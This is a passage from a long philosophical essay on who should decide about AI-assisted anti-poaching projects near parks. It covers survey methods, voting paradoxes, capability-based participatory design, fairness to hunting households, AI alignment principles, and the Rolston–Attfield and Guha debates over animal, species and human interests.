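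The protection is also incomplete. Of the 120 hunters in the example, about 100 would say yes, 80 truthfully and 20 because they rolled a 1. About 180 people would say yes in all, so a "yes" raises the chance that someone hunts from 20% to about 56%. That doesn't prove the person hunts, but it might still interest a ranger, so the interviewer should not record names. The survey also reveals roughly how many people in the village hunt. If it found that 40% of adults in one village set snares, a park could send more patrols there, or an analyst could add the figure to a risk map. The researchers should agree with residents beforehand on who will see the results.

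Some respondents don't follow the die's instructions. A farmer who has never poached may roll a 1 and hate having to say "yes" to a crime he didn't commit, and a hunter may not trust the die to hide his answer. If one in ten of the people who should say "yes" said "no", the share of "yes" answers would fall from 30% to 27%, and the estimated share of poachers would fall from 20% to 15.5%. A practice round with a harmless question helps people see how the die protects them.

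Freya St John and colleagues used the technique in *Identifying indicators of illegal behaviour* (2012) to estimate how many farmers in north-eastern South Africa were killing carnivores. They also asked less sensitive questions, including what the farmers thought of carnivores and how many other farmers they believed were killing them. The answers to these two questions helped to predict who was likely to have killed a carnivore. This suggests that attitude questions can help to identify groups in which illegal killing is common, although nobody could check the farmers' answers against what they had done. The farmers lived with predators, so the result may not apply to people who snare antelope for food.

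An interviewer could use the same die to ask what people think of hunting, which a count of hunters does not show. The question might be whether the park should let residents hunt antelope for meat. If the designers had consulted only a village's leaders, who all said no, and an estimated half of its adults said yes, the designers would know they had heard only one side.

### Votes, discussions and panels

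A secret ballot also protects people, and it shows how many are on each side. But it gives every voter the same weight, however much they have at stake. In the polluting-factory example from Bondi and colleagues, a vote of 80 households to 20 would show the disagreement, but not that the 20 would have to live with the pollution. Bondi and colleagues hold that each person's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value, matter in their own right. The majority's gain therefore cannot simply cancel out the minority's loss.

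A town could outvote herders over cameras on a trail that only the herders use. Counting each group's ballots separately would reveal the split, as long as the groups were large enough to keep individual votes secret. But the ballots would not show why the herders objected.

With more than two options, even the majority's wishes can be unclear, for example when three groups of equal size rank a fence, cameras and no project at all differently.

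| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herders | No project | Fence | Cameras |
| Farmers | Fence | Cameras | No project |
| Lodge workers | Cameras | No project | Fence |

Two out of three groups prefer the fence to cameras, two prefer no project to the fence, and two prefer cameras to no project. If the community first votes between the fence and cameras, the fence wins but then loses to no project. If it first votes between no project and the fence, no project wins but then loses to cameras. A park authority that wanted cameras could therefore get them by choosing the order of the votes.

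The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Bondi and colleagues point out that this does not rule out systems that work well in practice. Arrow's result is still a good reason to publish the full rankings as well as the winner.

Moderated discussion brings out reasons that a ballot doesn't record. The farmers might learn that the herders object to the cameras because of one well where women wash. But discussion favours confident speakers, and Dublin and colleagues found that managing dominant voices was critical even in separate focus groups. A discussion that aims for consensus can also hide the disagreement the designers are looking for. FLoD's single score for each group has this problem, because fourteen people who agree can pressure the fifteenth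 into giving in. The team could ask everyone to give a score privately before the group negotiates, and keep both the individual scores and the group's.

People can express disagreement without debating. Bondi and colleagues also mention storytelling, acting out a proposed design, and giving people a diary and a camera to record their surroundings. Residents of a village near a park could photograph the places where they would not want a camera trap, which might include places no designer would have known to ask about.

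Small panels are a third option. In the Diverse Voices method, which Friedman helped to develop, organisers hold informal sessions with people whom policymakers usually overlook. They ask what is missing from a draft proposal and how its wording might mislead decision-makers. A panel of five herders could read the rule for deleting photographs and notice that it makes no exception for children. Panels are good at finding unexpected objections, but five people cannot show how common a view is, and whoever chooses them can influence the result. Bondi and colleagues add that assembling such panels is still difficult.

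If a project has time for all three, it makes sense to hold the panels first, because they show which questions to ask. A secret survey or ballot can then estimate how many people share each objection, and participants in a discussion can look for changes that would address it. A project that starts with a ballot will only count opinions on the options its designers had already thought of.

### Telling silence from agreement

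Suppose 60 of a village's 300 adults come to a meeting about cameras, 45 raise their hands in favour and nobody objects. Those 45 are only 15% of the adults, but the designers could report that three quarters of those present agreed and that there was no opposition. The other 255 adults include people who were busy, didn't care, or thought it unwise to object in front of the chief.

The designers can start by making refusal as easy as agreement. A private ballot could offer "yes", "no" and "I have not decided", so that undecided people have an option besides staying quiet. People also need to know what effect a "no" would have, and that they would not lose their compensation for lost crops or their place in another scheme by choosing it.

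After a community meeting, the designers could visit a random sample of the people who stayed away. The meeting was probably a fair guide to the community's views if most of these people had been at market and liked the idea, but it was not if several say they never go to meetings the park calls.

An interviewer can test whether people are agreeing out of politeness by wording the same question in opposite ways. Half the respondents, chosen at random, hear "The penalties for poaching are fair", and the other half hear "The penalties for poaching are too harsh". If large majorities of both halves agree, many of them must be agreeing with the interviewer rather than giving their own opinion.

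Asking for details also helps distinguish support from politeness. People who want cameras can usually say where to put them, who should see the pictures and what would change their minds. People who are only being polite tend to leave these questions to the experts, but so do busy people who trust the project.

Finally, the team can return a week or two later, without the designers or the chief, to give people another chance to object. FLoD shows each group its scores on the same day, but a resident may want to discuss them at home first. If many people still won't answer, the project should publish how many and not count them as supporters.

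## The argument that the affected community should decide

A project team that uses these methods well may learn that most residents of a village oppose its cameras, and why, but it must still decide whose judgement should prevail. Bondi and colleagues argue that the people who live with a system must determine whether it brings about social good. Their argument has four premises, though they mostly imply the last.

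1. A project is for social good only if it is good for the people it affects.
2. No neutral measure settles what is good for them.
3. They know their own circumstances better than the designers do.
4. People who bear a project's main costs have a claim to decide on it.

If these are all true, the affected community should judge whether the project goes ahead.

Bondi and colleagues count a project as social good only if it takes steps to empower every member of the community. They doubt that any single set of rules could sort good projects from bad ones in every setting, and they treat residents as experts on how a project will affect them. They are more cautious about giving residents power over the project. The residents' representatives could end it, but so could the designers and the other partners. A village could therefore block a project it opposed, such as the use of cameras, but could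 not require anyone to carry out one it wanted, such as building a fence.

The premise about costs matters most to the conclusion. Without it, the argument shows only that residents are the best judges of whether a project is good for them, which may not give them the right to decide. A doctor may know best what a patient should eat without having the right to choose the patient's meals. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A park could also accept that its project isn't good for residents, stop calling it "AI for social good", and continue it.

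### Capabilities instead of totals

Bondi and colleagues call their framework PACT, short for Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies. Residents help choose a project's aims and later judge its results, and they and the designers think about those aims in terms of capabilities, an idea from Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Sen's definition of functionings as "the various things a person may value doing or being". A capability is the real opportunity to achieve one of these, whether or not the person takes it. In Sen's example, a man who fasts and a man who starves both go without food, but only the first could have eaten.

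A person's opportunities depend on their skills and traits, the resources they can get, and their surroundings. A woman who knows which plants treat a fever can't use that skill if the plants grow in a park she isn't allowed to enter. Bondi and colleagues give an example from policing that readily applies to rangers. Software that sends more officers to a district may protect people there from armed robbery and so let them do more in safety. But if the officers also deal harshly with people whom the police already treated worse than others, those people lose freedom and the gap between them and their neighbours grows.

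Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment, without which she thinks a life falls short of human dignity. Bondi and colleagues prefer to let each community choose its own capabilities by consensus. Using Nussbaum's list instead would not settle an argument about hunting. It includes being able to live with concern for animals and the natural world, which a designer could cite in favour of protecting elephants and a Waata hunter might cite in favour of the life he led among them.

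Bondi and colleagues reject the method of adding up everyone's benefits and choosing the plan with the largest total. Suppose 100 households live around a park that can afford one of two patrol plans. Plan A keeps rangers near the villages, which ends most snaring and leaves more antelope for tourists. Plan B sends them after armed gangs in the interior. The numbers are invented scores for how well each household can feed itself, stay safe and live as it wants.

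| | Households | Score today | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodge workers | 60 | 40 | 45 | 42 |
| Farmers | 30 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| Hunting households | 10 | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| Total for all 100 | | 3,300 | 3,510 | 3,490 |

Plan A has the larger total, but it takes the hunting households, already the worst off, from 15 to 3. Bondi and colleagues compare this with a common fault in machine learning, where a model trained mostly on one kind of example does badly on the rare kinds. They also reject the weaker standard that any net improvement is good, which Plan A meets too because its total is higher than today's.

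Dishaw's *Ethical Reasoning in AI for Social Impact* describes a similar choice that students in a Harvard course discussed in spring 2021. An algorithm sorts ten young people into groups to help them stop using drugs. If it puts the three heaviest users together, they have no chance of recovery and the other seven have a 90% chance each, so the expected number of recoveries is 6.3. If it spreads the heaviest users across groups, their chances rise to 30% or 40%, the others' chances fall to 50% or 60%, and the expected number drops to 4.8.

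The students also learned pairwise comparison, which sets one person's possible loss against one other person's, without adding up losses across people, and favours whoever has more to lose. In the park, a hunting household is 13 points worse off under plan A than under plan B, and a lodge household is 3 points worse off under plan B than under plan A. The method therefore favours plan B, however many lodge households there are. Taken strictly, though, it would spare one household a loss of 13 even if a thousand others each lost 12. As a compromise, one group of students proposed guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of recovery and then maximising the total. The park could likewise rule out any plan that leaves a household below 10 points.

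This is a good reason not to rely on totals, but it doesn't yet show that the community should decide. A careful designer in another country could also reject plan A, but would lack figures for people's capabilities. Bondi and colleagues admit that capabilities are hard to measure, and they don't endorse a method for measuring them. Someone who has gone without meat is likely to know better than a designer how much a household loses when the snares are gone.

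### Can outsiders know better?

The premise that no neutral measure exists seems too strong if it means that outsiders can know nothing about what is good for a village. They can know that hunger is bad without asking the villagers. But that doesn't settle how much weight hunger, danger and lost tradition should each get, which is usually what a park's managers and its neighbours disagree about.

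Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask when the people an AI system affects should set its rules and when experts should. They divide the task into finding the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them. Experts and the public could share this work if, for instance, residents listed the reasons and experts added any they had missed, such as the risk of catching a disease from bushmeat. Steingrüber and Baum also notice a tension in arguments like the one for community authority. Someone who defers to residents because values are uncertain must still be fairly sure that imposing values on people is wrong. They suggest that we may be more certain of some moral claims than of others, which seems a fair answer.

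A more serious worry is that people adapt their wishes to hardship. Sen observed that someone with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone from a luckier background. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than the men and saw little point in complaining. Her acceptance was poor evidence that the arrangement was good for her. A designer might reason the same way about a man who has never had the chance of a steady wage and says that all he wants is to keep snaring.

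This objection gives as much reason to doubt a village's agreement as its refusal. Residents might accept cameras because park managers have turned down so many of their requests that they no longer make any. A designer who questions only the refusals is using the idea of adaptation to get an answer that favors the project.

The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns outsiders against seeing adaptation everywhere. People often choose something that is bad for them in one way because their other options are worse, and this doesn't mean their preferences are distorted. She suspects adaptation when a preference damages someone's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. Even then, she treats the suspicion as a reason to talk with the person, not to overrule them. Her approach suits the Zimbabwean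 hunters who named unemployment as a motive. A project could offer some of them jobs and then ask again about the snares. If it has no jobs to offer, it can't claim to know what they would say if they had work.

Residents can also be wrong about facts. A village might refuse cameras because people falsely believe that the cameras record conversations. Living beside a park teaches people a lot about crop raids and rangers, but not about how cameras work. The designers can open a camera and let someone the village trusts inspect it. If residents still refuse, they probably had other reasons too.

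A large vote can correct individual mistakes if the voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Under those conditions, according to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, it is right about 2% of the time. Neighbours who have all heard the same rumour don't judge independently. Steingrüber and Baum add that a group of experts could claim the same benefit for its own votes, and that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer. There is a correct answer about what a camera records, but people dispute whether there is one about the morality of hunting elephants.

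Designers make mistakes too, and other people usually bear the consequences. If cameras do as little against rhino poaching as the study around Kruger suggested, a village that accepted them would have given up its privacy for little benefit, while the designers would still have gained a publication. This is a reason to let residents decide when the evidence is mixed. The reason is weaker when a mistake by the village could wipe out a species, because people elsewhere would also lose something.

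### When the community overrides its own members

If each of the 100 households voted for the plan that left it better off, plan A would win by 60 to 40. The hunting households would lose out, just as they did when the plans were judged by their totals. In other villages, the losers could be women or recent migrants, who might not be allowed to vote at all.

Bondi and colleagues would protect the hunting households' basic entitlements from such a vote. This sets a limit on the community's authority that the community didn't choose. Suppose a village agrees, by its own custom, that women have no say about the forest. Under the framework, designers should let the community define what is good, but also reject a definition that shuts out half its members. They can do both only if residents decide within limits, and someone, possibly an outsider, then has to judge when a decision has crossed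 them.

The premise that people know their own circumstances best helps a little here, because it applies to small groups as well as whole villages. Lodge workers have no special knowledge of what it is like to live without snared meat, so if any group's word on that should carry extra weight, it is the hunting households'.

How much extra weight a stronger claim should get is a separate question. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk about AI systems that affect people in different ways, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view of fairness. According to the talk's abstract, this view holds that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A household that could go hungry has a stronger claim than one that could lose a few tips from tourists, but the weaker claim still counts, whereas strict pairwise comparison would ignore it.

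Giving every group a veto does not solve the problem either, because blocking a project can also hurt a minority. If hunters and their relatives vote down all new patrols, a widow who keeps losing goats to an armed gang goes unprotected. Letting any objection stop the project would favour people who are comfortable with things as they are over those who, like her, are already badly off. A group's veto makes most sense where the project threatens something basic, such as food, safety or a recognised right to land.

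### Who has authority over hunting?

People don't gain a claim to decide just because they lose the most from a project. Burglars lose the most from a burglar alarm, but nobody asks their permission to install one. To have a claim, people must lose something they were entitled to, and a government can say that nobody is entitled to meat from a park. The hunting is illegal, and the state, not a village, has the right to change that.

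A village can refuse a project's cameras without changing the law, since poaching remains illegal and rangers can still patrol. Many of the project's burdens also fall on people who break no law, such as a herder whose picture ends up on a ranger's phone. The state's authority over hunting does not address that herder's complaint. In some places Indigenous peoples also have a legal right to be asked for their consent, whatever the hunting law says.

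Steingrüber and Baum distinguish authority, which gives people a real reason to obey, from coercive power, which only restricts what they can do. They point out that an AI system doesn't coerce people who can easily go elsewhere. Someone whose digital assistant refuses to buy meat can use another assistant or walk to the shop. A villager can't choose who runs the park, so a patrol plan needs more justification than an assistant's settings. Rangers have coercive power either way, and the dispute is over whether the hunting law also has authority.

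One argument that the affected community should decide appeals to a duty of fair play, which Dishaw takes from the philosopher John Rawls. When people work together under rules that limit everyone's freedom, those who keep the rules can expect the same from others who share in the benefits. For Rawls, the duty holds only if the arrangement is reasonably just and the person has willingly accepted what it offers.

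The Harvard course applied this idea to a project that used AI to schedule security staff on public transport in Los Angeles to deter fare evasion. A rider who never pays depends on those who do, which seems unfair to them and gives the project a moral purpose. The students then read *Justice, Deviance, and the Dark Ghetto* (2007), in which the philosopher Tommie Shelby asks what the black residents of poor American ghettos owe to a society that treats them unjustly.

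Shelby distinguishes civic obligations from natural duties. People owe civic obligations, such as obeying the law because it is the law, to fellow citizens who treat them fairly in return. Once a society is unjust beyond a tolerable limit, the people it wrongs no longer have these obligations. They still have natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone, such as not being cruel and not causing unnecessary suffering. On this view, a poor rider whose unpaid fare harms nobody may have done nothing wrong. Dishaw used the argument to make students ask whether reducing fare evasion is worth pursuing at all.

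Shelby later went further in his book *Dark Ghettos*, writing that refusing to respect the law, among other things, "can be a healthy expression of self-respect" (quoted in Dawson 2019, *Articulated Darkness*). *Dark Mores* praises the book but objects that relations in a racist society are too unequal for reciprocity to serve as a central norm. If correct, this objection also undermines the fair play argument, which depends on reciprocity.

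### From unpaid fares to poaching

Neither Shelby nor the Harvard course applies these ideas to poaching. The cases differ in who benefits, how unjust the society is, and what harm the lawbreaker does.

The duty of fair play applies to people who benefit from an arrangement, as a fare dodger benefits from the train. The Waata whom the colonial government moved out of Tsavo in 1948 got almost nothing from the park, so they took no unfair advantage of anyone by hunting there. The duty hardly applies to them, even without Shelby's argument. It applies much better to the landowners at Kilitome in Kenya, who agreed not to hunt in return for rent. A landowner who took the rent and still set snares would be taking advantage of neighbours who kept their word. The duty would weaken if the rent stopped.

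Shelby's limit concerns the injustice of a whole society, so one bad law is not enough to exceed it. He suggests drawing the line at basic constitutional rights. Colonial Kenya was surely past that line in 1948, since Africans could not vote for the colony's legislature. Kenya today is harder to judge. Its citizens vote, and since 1977 its hunting ban has applied to rich foreigners as well as to villagers. A family that never got its land back still has a serious grievance, and could have a claim to compensation or to use the land again, but it may still be obliged to obey the law in general.

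The comparison with unpaid fares fails most clearly on harm. One unpaid fare makes almost no difference to a railway, but a dead elephant takes many years to replace, and a snare set for antelope can just as easily kill a leopard or a neighbour's goat. Shelby's argument doesn't excuse people who cause serious harm, because people who are treated unjustly still have natural duties. Nor does it excuse an ivory dealer whom nobody has dispossessed.

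The argument does seem to work for a family that the state shut out of its hunting ground without a vote or compensation, and that now hunts common antelope for food, in numbers the herd can sustain. This case is narrow and hard for an outsider to recognise. Even here, rangers might have good reason to limit the hunting, and the state's lack of authority would not give the village council a right to issue licences.

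The designers could no longer assume that stopping this family is good simply because its hunting is illegal. Patrol software that labels every snare as poaching relies on that assumption. To defend the label, the designers would have to show that the snares harm wildlife or other people.

### Principles that both sides could accept

Iason Gabriel, who works on AI ethics at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find principles that people with different values could all accept as fair, rather than to start by asking which side should win. In his view, even someone who had discovered the true morality could not expect to persuade everybody else of it, and building it into a powerful technology anyway could become a form of domination. He was writing about AI systems in general, including much more powerful ones than a patrol planner,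 but a park and its neighbours face the same problem on a smaller scale.

Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. One is to look for principles that people may already agree on for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising candidate. A Waata elder and a donor in London could both support a right to protection from violence, which would rule out shooting suspected poachers on sight. But he concedes that the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid things and are little help in choosing between goals. A park could not use them to choose between two lawful patrol plans.

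Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests, tentatively, that they would favour principles that help the worst off. In the invented park, that means plan B. But the veil doesn't guarantee this result. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 households would expect a score of 35.1 under plan A and 34.9 under plan B, so they would choose plan A unless they wanted to avoid the risk of ending up with a score of 3.

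The remaining way is to vote and deliberate, which can make a principle binding because people have actually endorsed it. Gabriel thinks weaker forms of AI may not need this kind of legitimacy, but systems that make decisions on a national or international scale may. One patrol plan is hardly a decision on that scale, but a default definition of poaching in software used by hundreds of parks might be.

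Gabriel differs from Bondi and colleagues mainly in not leaving the decision to whoever lives in a place. He denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how AI is used there, and he would limit its use in oppressive practices even where most of a society supports them. This limit applies to a village that silences its women and to a state that evicts a village. It comes close to the basic entitlements that Bondi and colleagues defend, but Gabriel wants people everywhere to be able to endorse it.

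Gabriel has since put more weight on the process. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that an AI system's principles should come from fair processes, and that people whose lives a system influences are owed a justification for how it operates. On this view, an anti-poaching project would owe a justification to the hunter as well as to the park.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, a paper with Gabriel among its authors, give the idea of agreement a mathematical form. People freely join an agreement when each expects to do better with it than without it. If Δu_i(x) is what person i gains from arrangement x, the best arrangement is the one that maximises

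Π_i Δu_i(x),

the product of everyone's gains. Let one household bargain for each group in the park. Plan A brings gains of 5 and 1 and a loss of 12, so the hunting household would refuse it. Plan B brings gains of 2, 2 and 1, with a product of 4, so all three could agree to it. Multiplying protects minorities better than adding does, because one person who gains nothing brings the whole product down to zero.

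Real negotiations are slow, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to approximate them, for example by simulating what the parties would say or by following rules from earlier agreements. They accept that actual bargaining is especially important in new situations with many parties. A park about to install its first cameras fits that description, and a simulation of the villagers there would include only the opinions its designers thought to include.

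The result also depends on the starting point for measuring gains. The table measures them from today, when hunting households still eat snared meat. A warden could object that nobody has a right to that meat, and start instead from the 3 points those households would have if everyone obeyed the law. They would then lose nothing under Plan A. The parties can't agree on a starting point without settling whether the hunting law has authority over these households, which is their original disagreement.

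Steingrüber and Baum raise two more difficulties with basing an AI system's rules on agreement. The procedure for reaching agreement needs its own rules, such as one vote for each adult, and some people may reasonably reject those. The rules that everyone accepts may also be too minimal to be useful. They conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and that a mixture of the two is likely to work better in at least some settings.

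In the village that sees nothing wrong with hunting elephants, designers and residents might agree only that rangers must not shoot suspects and that the park should delete pictures of herders. They might still share no principle about whether anyone may kill an elephant. If the project ended at that point, the existing hunting law would stay in force, so the side it favours would have less reason to seek an agreement.

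## The interests of animals, distant publics and future people

An agreement that suits both the designers and a village could still be bad for the elephants, which have no say in it. Future people, who might be born after elephants go extinct, have no say either, and people in other countries are rarely consulted. If any of these have a stake in the outcome, a community may be unable to settle some questions alone, however strong its claim to run its own affairs.

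### What an elephant has at stake

One argument for letting the community decide was that the people a project harms most have a claim to decide on it. When a village permits elephant hunting, the elephant is harmed most. It can feel pain and fear, and a hunter who kills it may take away decades of life among its relatives.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that only things with interests can have legal or moral standing, because a representative needs interests to represent. He was answering a proposal to let conservation groups go to court on behalf of trees and forests. An elephant easily passes Feinberg's test, but a forest probably doesn't, and neither does a species, which can't feel anything.

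A villager could accept this argument and still ask who should represent the elephants and how much their interests count. A computer scientist in Boston has no more authority to represent them than a hunter does. The argument also applies to more animals than most designers have in mind. An antelope can struggle in a snare for hours, but cattle suffer too, so a designer who eats beef needs a reason besides the animal's pain to stop a hungry family from eating antelope.

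The philosopher Robin Attfield (1998) gives a partial answer to how human and animal interests should be weighed in *Saving Nature, Feeding People and Ethics*. He refuses to always put human interests first, because an animal's basic needs sometimes conflict with human wants that are not basic. On this view, an elephant's life outweighs an ivory dealer's profit and probably a young man's prestige, but it doesn't clearly outweigh a household's only meat.

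### Saving the species by killing the animal

Many people who object to elephant hunting are concerned about the species. The philosopher Holmes Rolston asked whether a collector may wipe out a rare butterfly to raise the price of the specimens he already owns. Doing so seems wrong even if butterflies feel nothing. Rolston argues that this is because a species has value in itself, usually more than any single member, since extinction ends a whole line of descent.

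Attfield reaches a similar conclusion without giving the species any value of its own. Killing the last members of a species also prevents countless future members from living, so their deaths matter more than the deaths of the same number of common animals. The same reasoning seems to make it bad whenever a park holds fewer elephants than it could, which would count against every farm beside the park. Attfield avoids this result by also counting the needs of the people on the farms.

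Concern for a species and concern for each animal conflict when a park has too many elephants. After Tsavo's herds had stripped the vegetation and begun to starve, a cull might have left more food for the surviving elephants and other animals. People who care about the species can support a cull if enough elephants remain, but those who care about each elephant have to object unless the animals would otherwise die more slowly of hunger.

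Selling a hunt can raise the same problem. A Texas hunting club auctioned the right to shoot a black rhino in Namibia and said the money would help save other rhinos. Namibian officials were to go along to make sure the hunter shot the right type of animal, usually an old male that no longer breeds. An opinion piece in Live Science rejected killing one rhino to save others, arguing that every individual's life matters. Supporters of this view call it compassionate conservation. According to Mutinhima and colleagues, its critics answer that putting individuals first would make conservation ineffective and disregard societies with long traditions of hunting.

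The philosopher J. Baird Callicott claimed in 1980 that animal liberation and environmental ethics were inconsistent, and Tom Regan called the readiness to sacrifice individuals for the whole "environmental fascism". Jamieson (1997), in *Animal Liberation Is an Environmental Ethic*, disputed Callicott's claim. Animal liberation and environmental ethics both give reasons to oppose most poaching of rare animals, since it harms the individual and endangers the species.

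Designers of patrol software choose between these views when they set its objective. Each animal saved counts as a gain if the objective is the number of snares removed. If the objective is instead to maximise the wildlife left at the end of the season, the software would allow any number of deaths that made the final total larger.

### What other people could lose

People who live far from elephants may object to hunting because they would lose something themselves, such as a safari or the pleasure of knowing that wild elephants exist, or because they think hunting elephants is wrong. The philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they judge right as citizens. The distinction matters here because the two objections need different answers. The total loss depends on how much each person loses and how many people are affected, but the judgement that hunting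 is wrong has to be supported by reasons, however many people share it.

Most distant people lose something when an elephant is killed, but not much. A Briton who is sad to hear that a village has shot an elephant loses much less than a farmer whose harvest an elephant has eaten. Distant people have a stronger complaint when what is at risk is irreplaceable. If a family owned the only copy of a great piece of music, many people would think it wrong for the family to burn it. By the same reasoning, distant people have more grounds to object to the loss of the last herd of forest elephants than to the loss of one of thirty herds of savannah elephants.

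If a species goes extinct, future people lose it permanently, and they can't object in time. Bryan Norton, another environmental philosopher, holds that people alive now shouldn't seriously reduce the range of options they leave their successors. The claim of future people is probably the hardest of the three for a community to dismiss, because those people include its own grandchildren. Attfield makes the same point about rhinos in Zimbabwe, which he argues should be protected partly in the interest of future Zimbabweans.

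A village can still reply that poverty reduces its grandchildren's options too, and that its hunting won't cause an extinction. Each village can be right about its own hunting even if all the villages together would cause one. Suppose a region has 1,000 elephants and the herd would grow by 5% a year without hunting. Hunters could take 50 a year without shrinking it. A village that took 20 could truthfully call its own hunting sustainable, but ten such villages would take 200. This is a good argument for a regional limit on hunting. It doesn't show that people on another continent should set the limit, or that any one village should bear the whole reduction by having its quota cut to zero.

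### Rolston's case for sometimes putting nature first

Rolston (1996), in *Feeding People versus Saving Nature*, took on the view that hungry people must always come before wildlife. His argument has eight premises, which he joined with "and":

1. People already spend money on other worthwhile things, such as Christmas gifts, college and concerts, while others go hungry.
2. Rich countries close their borders to the poor to protect what they value.
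3. Wealth is unjustly distributed, and those who have it refuse to redistribute it.
4. They also refuse to give enough to charity from wealth they hold justly.
5. A fifth of the world's people consume four fifths of what it produces.
6. High birth rates cancel out progress against poverty.
7. Existing farmland yields little, and the wild land that would replace it would probably yield little too.
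8. Important natural values are at stake, including the survival of species.

He concluded that people ought sometimes to save nature instead of feeding the hungry.

Rolston added that many of the "ands" could be "ors", because he was weighing considerations and not giving a proof. Refuting one premise therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it is also hard to say how many refutations would. The conclusion is modest, and Attfield, his critic, also answers with a "heavily conditional 'yes'".

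Most of the disagreement is about particular cases. The number of black rhinos in Africa had fallen from 65,000 to 2,500 in twenty years, and Zimbabwe had killed more than 150 poachers under a shoot-to-kill policy. Rolston thought the policy was right and the rhino should come first "even if this costs human lives". His eight premises support, at most, keeping land wild when people could farm it, and none of them supports shooting anyone. Attfield points out that anyone who opposes the death penalty or believes in a fair trial has reason to reject the policy.

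Attfield also disputes the first premise. People may be wrong to spend money on Christmas gifts while others starve, so the habit doesn't show what they ought to do. The next four premises have a similar weakness, since they mostly describe what rich people do wrong, yet acting on the conclusion harms the hungry person at the edge of the reserve. Rolston partly recognized this when he wrote that the right of the poor may be less to develop land as they please than to have a fairer share of what the rich think they own.

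Attfield objects to Rolston's description of human population growth as a kind of cancer, because each additional person has value of their own, unlike a cancer. He also cites research on the Akamba of Kenya, whose land became greener and more productive as their numbers grew, although experts had predicted it would turn to desert. Attfield admits that people had planted the trees there, so the case shows that population growth needn't ruin farmland, but it is little evidence about whether rhinos could live there.

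Attfield's main reply is that genuine development must be sustainable, and sustainable development usually leaves room for wildlife, so real conflicts will be rare. Rolston (1998), in *Saving Nature, Feeding People, and the Foundations of Ethics*, answered with the example of Chitwan National Park in Nepal, a refuge for tigers and rhinos. Many settlers had moved into the surrounding lowlands after a campaign against malaria, and half of the region's people were desperately poor. The army stopped villagers from grazing cattle or cutting timber in the park, but they could cut thatching grass on a few days a year, and village committees received 30% of the park's income. Rolston thought that if Nepal waited for better development policies before protecting the park, the tigers would be gone. He seems right that farming can be sustainable for centuries without leaving room for tigers.

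The philosopher Andrew Brennan objected that Rolston divided the world into "them" and "us" and left out the history and politics that make people poor. He opposed closing off wild places "while hungry people die at the fences". Rolston replied that he had also condemned inequality, and that anyone who waited until its causes were fixed had already decided against the tigers. This is a fair reply about timing, but Rolston's account of Chitwan supports Brennan's complaint about history. Rolston wrote that malaria had made the area impossible to live in all year until the 1950s, although the Tharu, an Indigenous people, had lived in the valley long before that.

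In *Nature above people*, Siurua (2006) makes three objections to Rolston's argument. First, residents often see exclusion from a reserve as illegitimate, and conservation then fails because it needs their cooperation. Second, Rolston overlooks many places where people use wild land without destroying it. Third, his "we" sometimes means concerned North Americans and sometimes all of humanity, which presents a minority's values as everyone's. The first objection depends on evidence about what happens when parks exclude people. The third applies directly to designers, because the "we" in "we must save the elephants" is ambiguous in the same way.

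Rolston would let people who already live in a reserve continue traditional uses of the land that had left its wildlife intact. The Waata had hunted elephants around Tsavo with bows for generations, and elephants were still there. Oddly, Rolston's rule may have given the Waata a better claim to stay as elephant hunters than to stay and build a clinic.

### Guha's criticism of exported wilderness

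In *Radical American Environmentalism and Wilderness Preservation* (1989), the Indian historian Ramachandra Guha had already questioned who "we" are. He argued that setting land aside as wilderness made some sense in the United States, which was rich and had plenty of space, but that in India, where peasants had long lived in and used the forests, it took land from the poor to benefit the rich. His main example was Project Tiger, which created reserves by moving villages out. Guha identified its supporters as international conservation organisations and former hunters from the old elite. He also thought that a focus on wilderness drew attention away from what he saw as the larger causes of environmental damage, militarism and overconsumption in rich countries.

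The American idea appears in the Wilderness Act of 1964, which defined wilderness as land where man "is a visitor who does not remain". *The Hidden Cost of Paradise* (Dowie, 2006) connects this definition to the removal of Indigenous people from protected areas elsewhere. Rolston used almost the same words in his 1998 reply. Chitwan also fits Guha's description well. It began as a hunting ground for Nepal's rulers, and the Smithsonian Institution and the World Wide Fund for Nature later ran a tiger project there that recommended enlarging it.

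Guha's criticism shows who bore the burden of these reserves, but it doesn't show that the tigers weren't worth saving. People can protect tigers without believing that the land must be uninhabited. An idea isn't wrong because it came from America, and in much of Africa the exclusion of hunters came from European colonial law. Shanker and Oommen (2021) call Guha's paper a landmark and write that exclusionary conservation still has wide support. One defence of it, *Half the earth for people (or more)*, argues that preserving the world's species requires many more strictly protected areas, and acknowledges the displacement of vulnerable people as a main objection.

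Guha's criticism is a reason for an AI project to compare who gains from protection with who loses by it. If tourists, donors and researchers get most of the benefit and the nearest villages lose their grazing, the criticism applies even if nobody involved is trying to preserve wilderness.

### The dispute over hunting trophies

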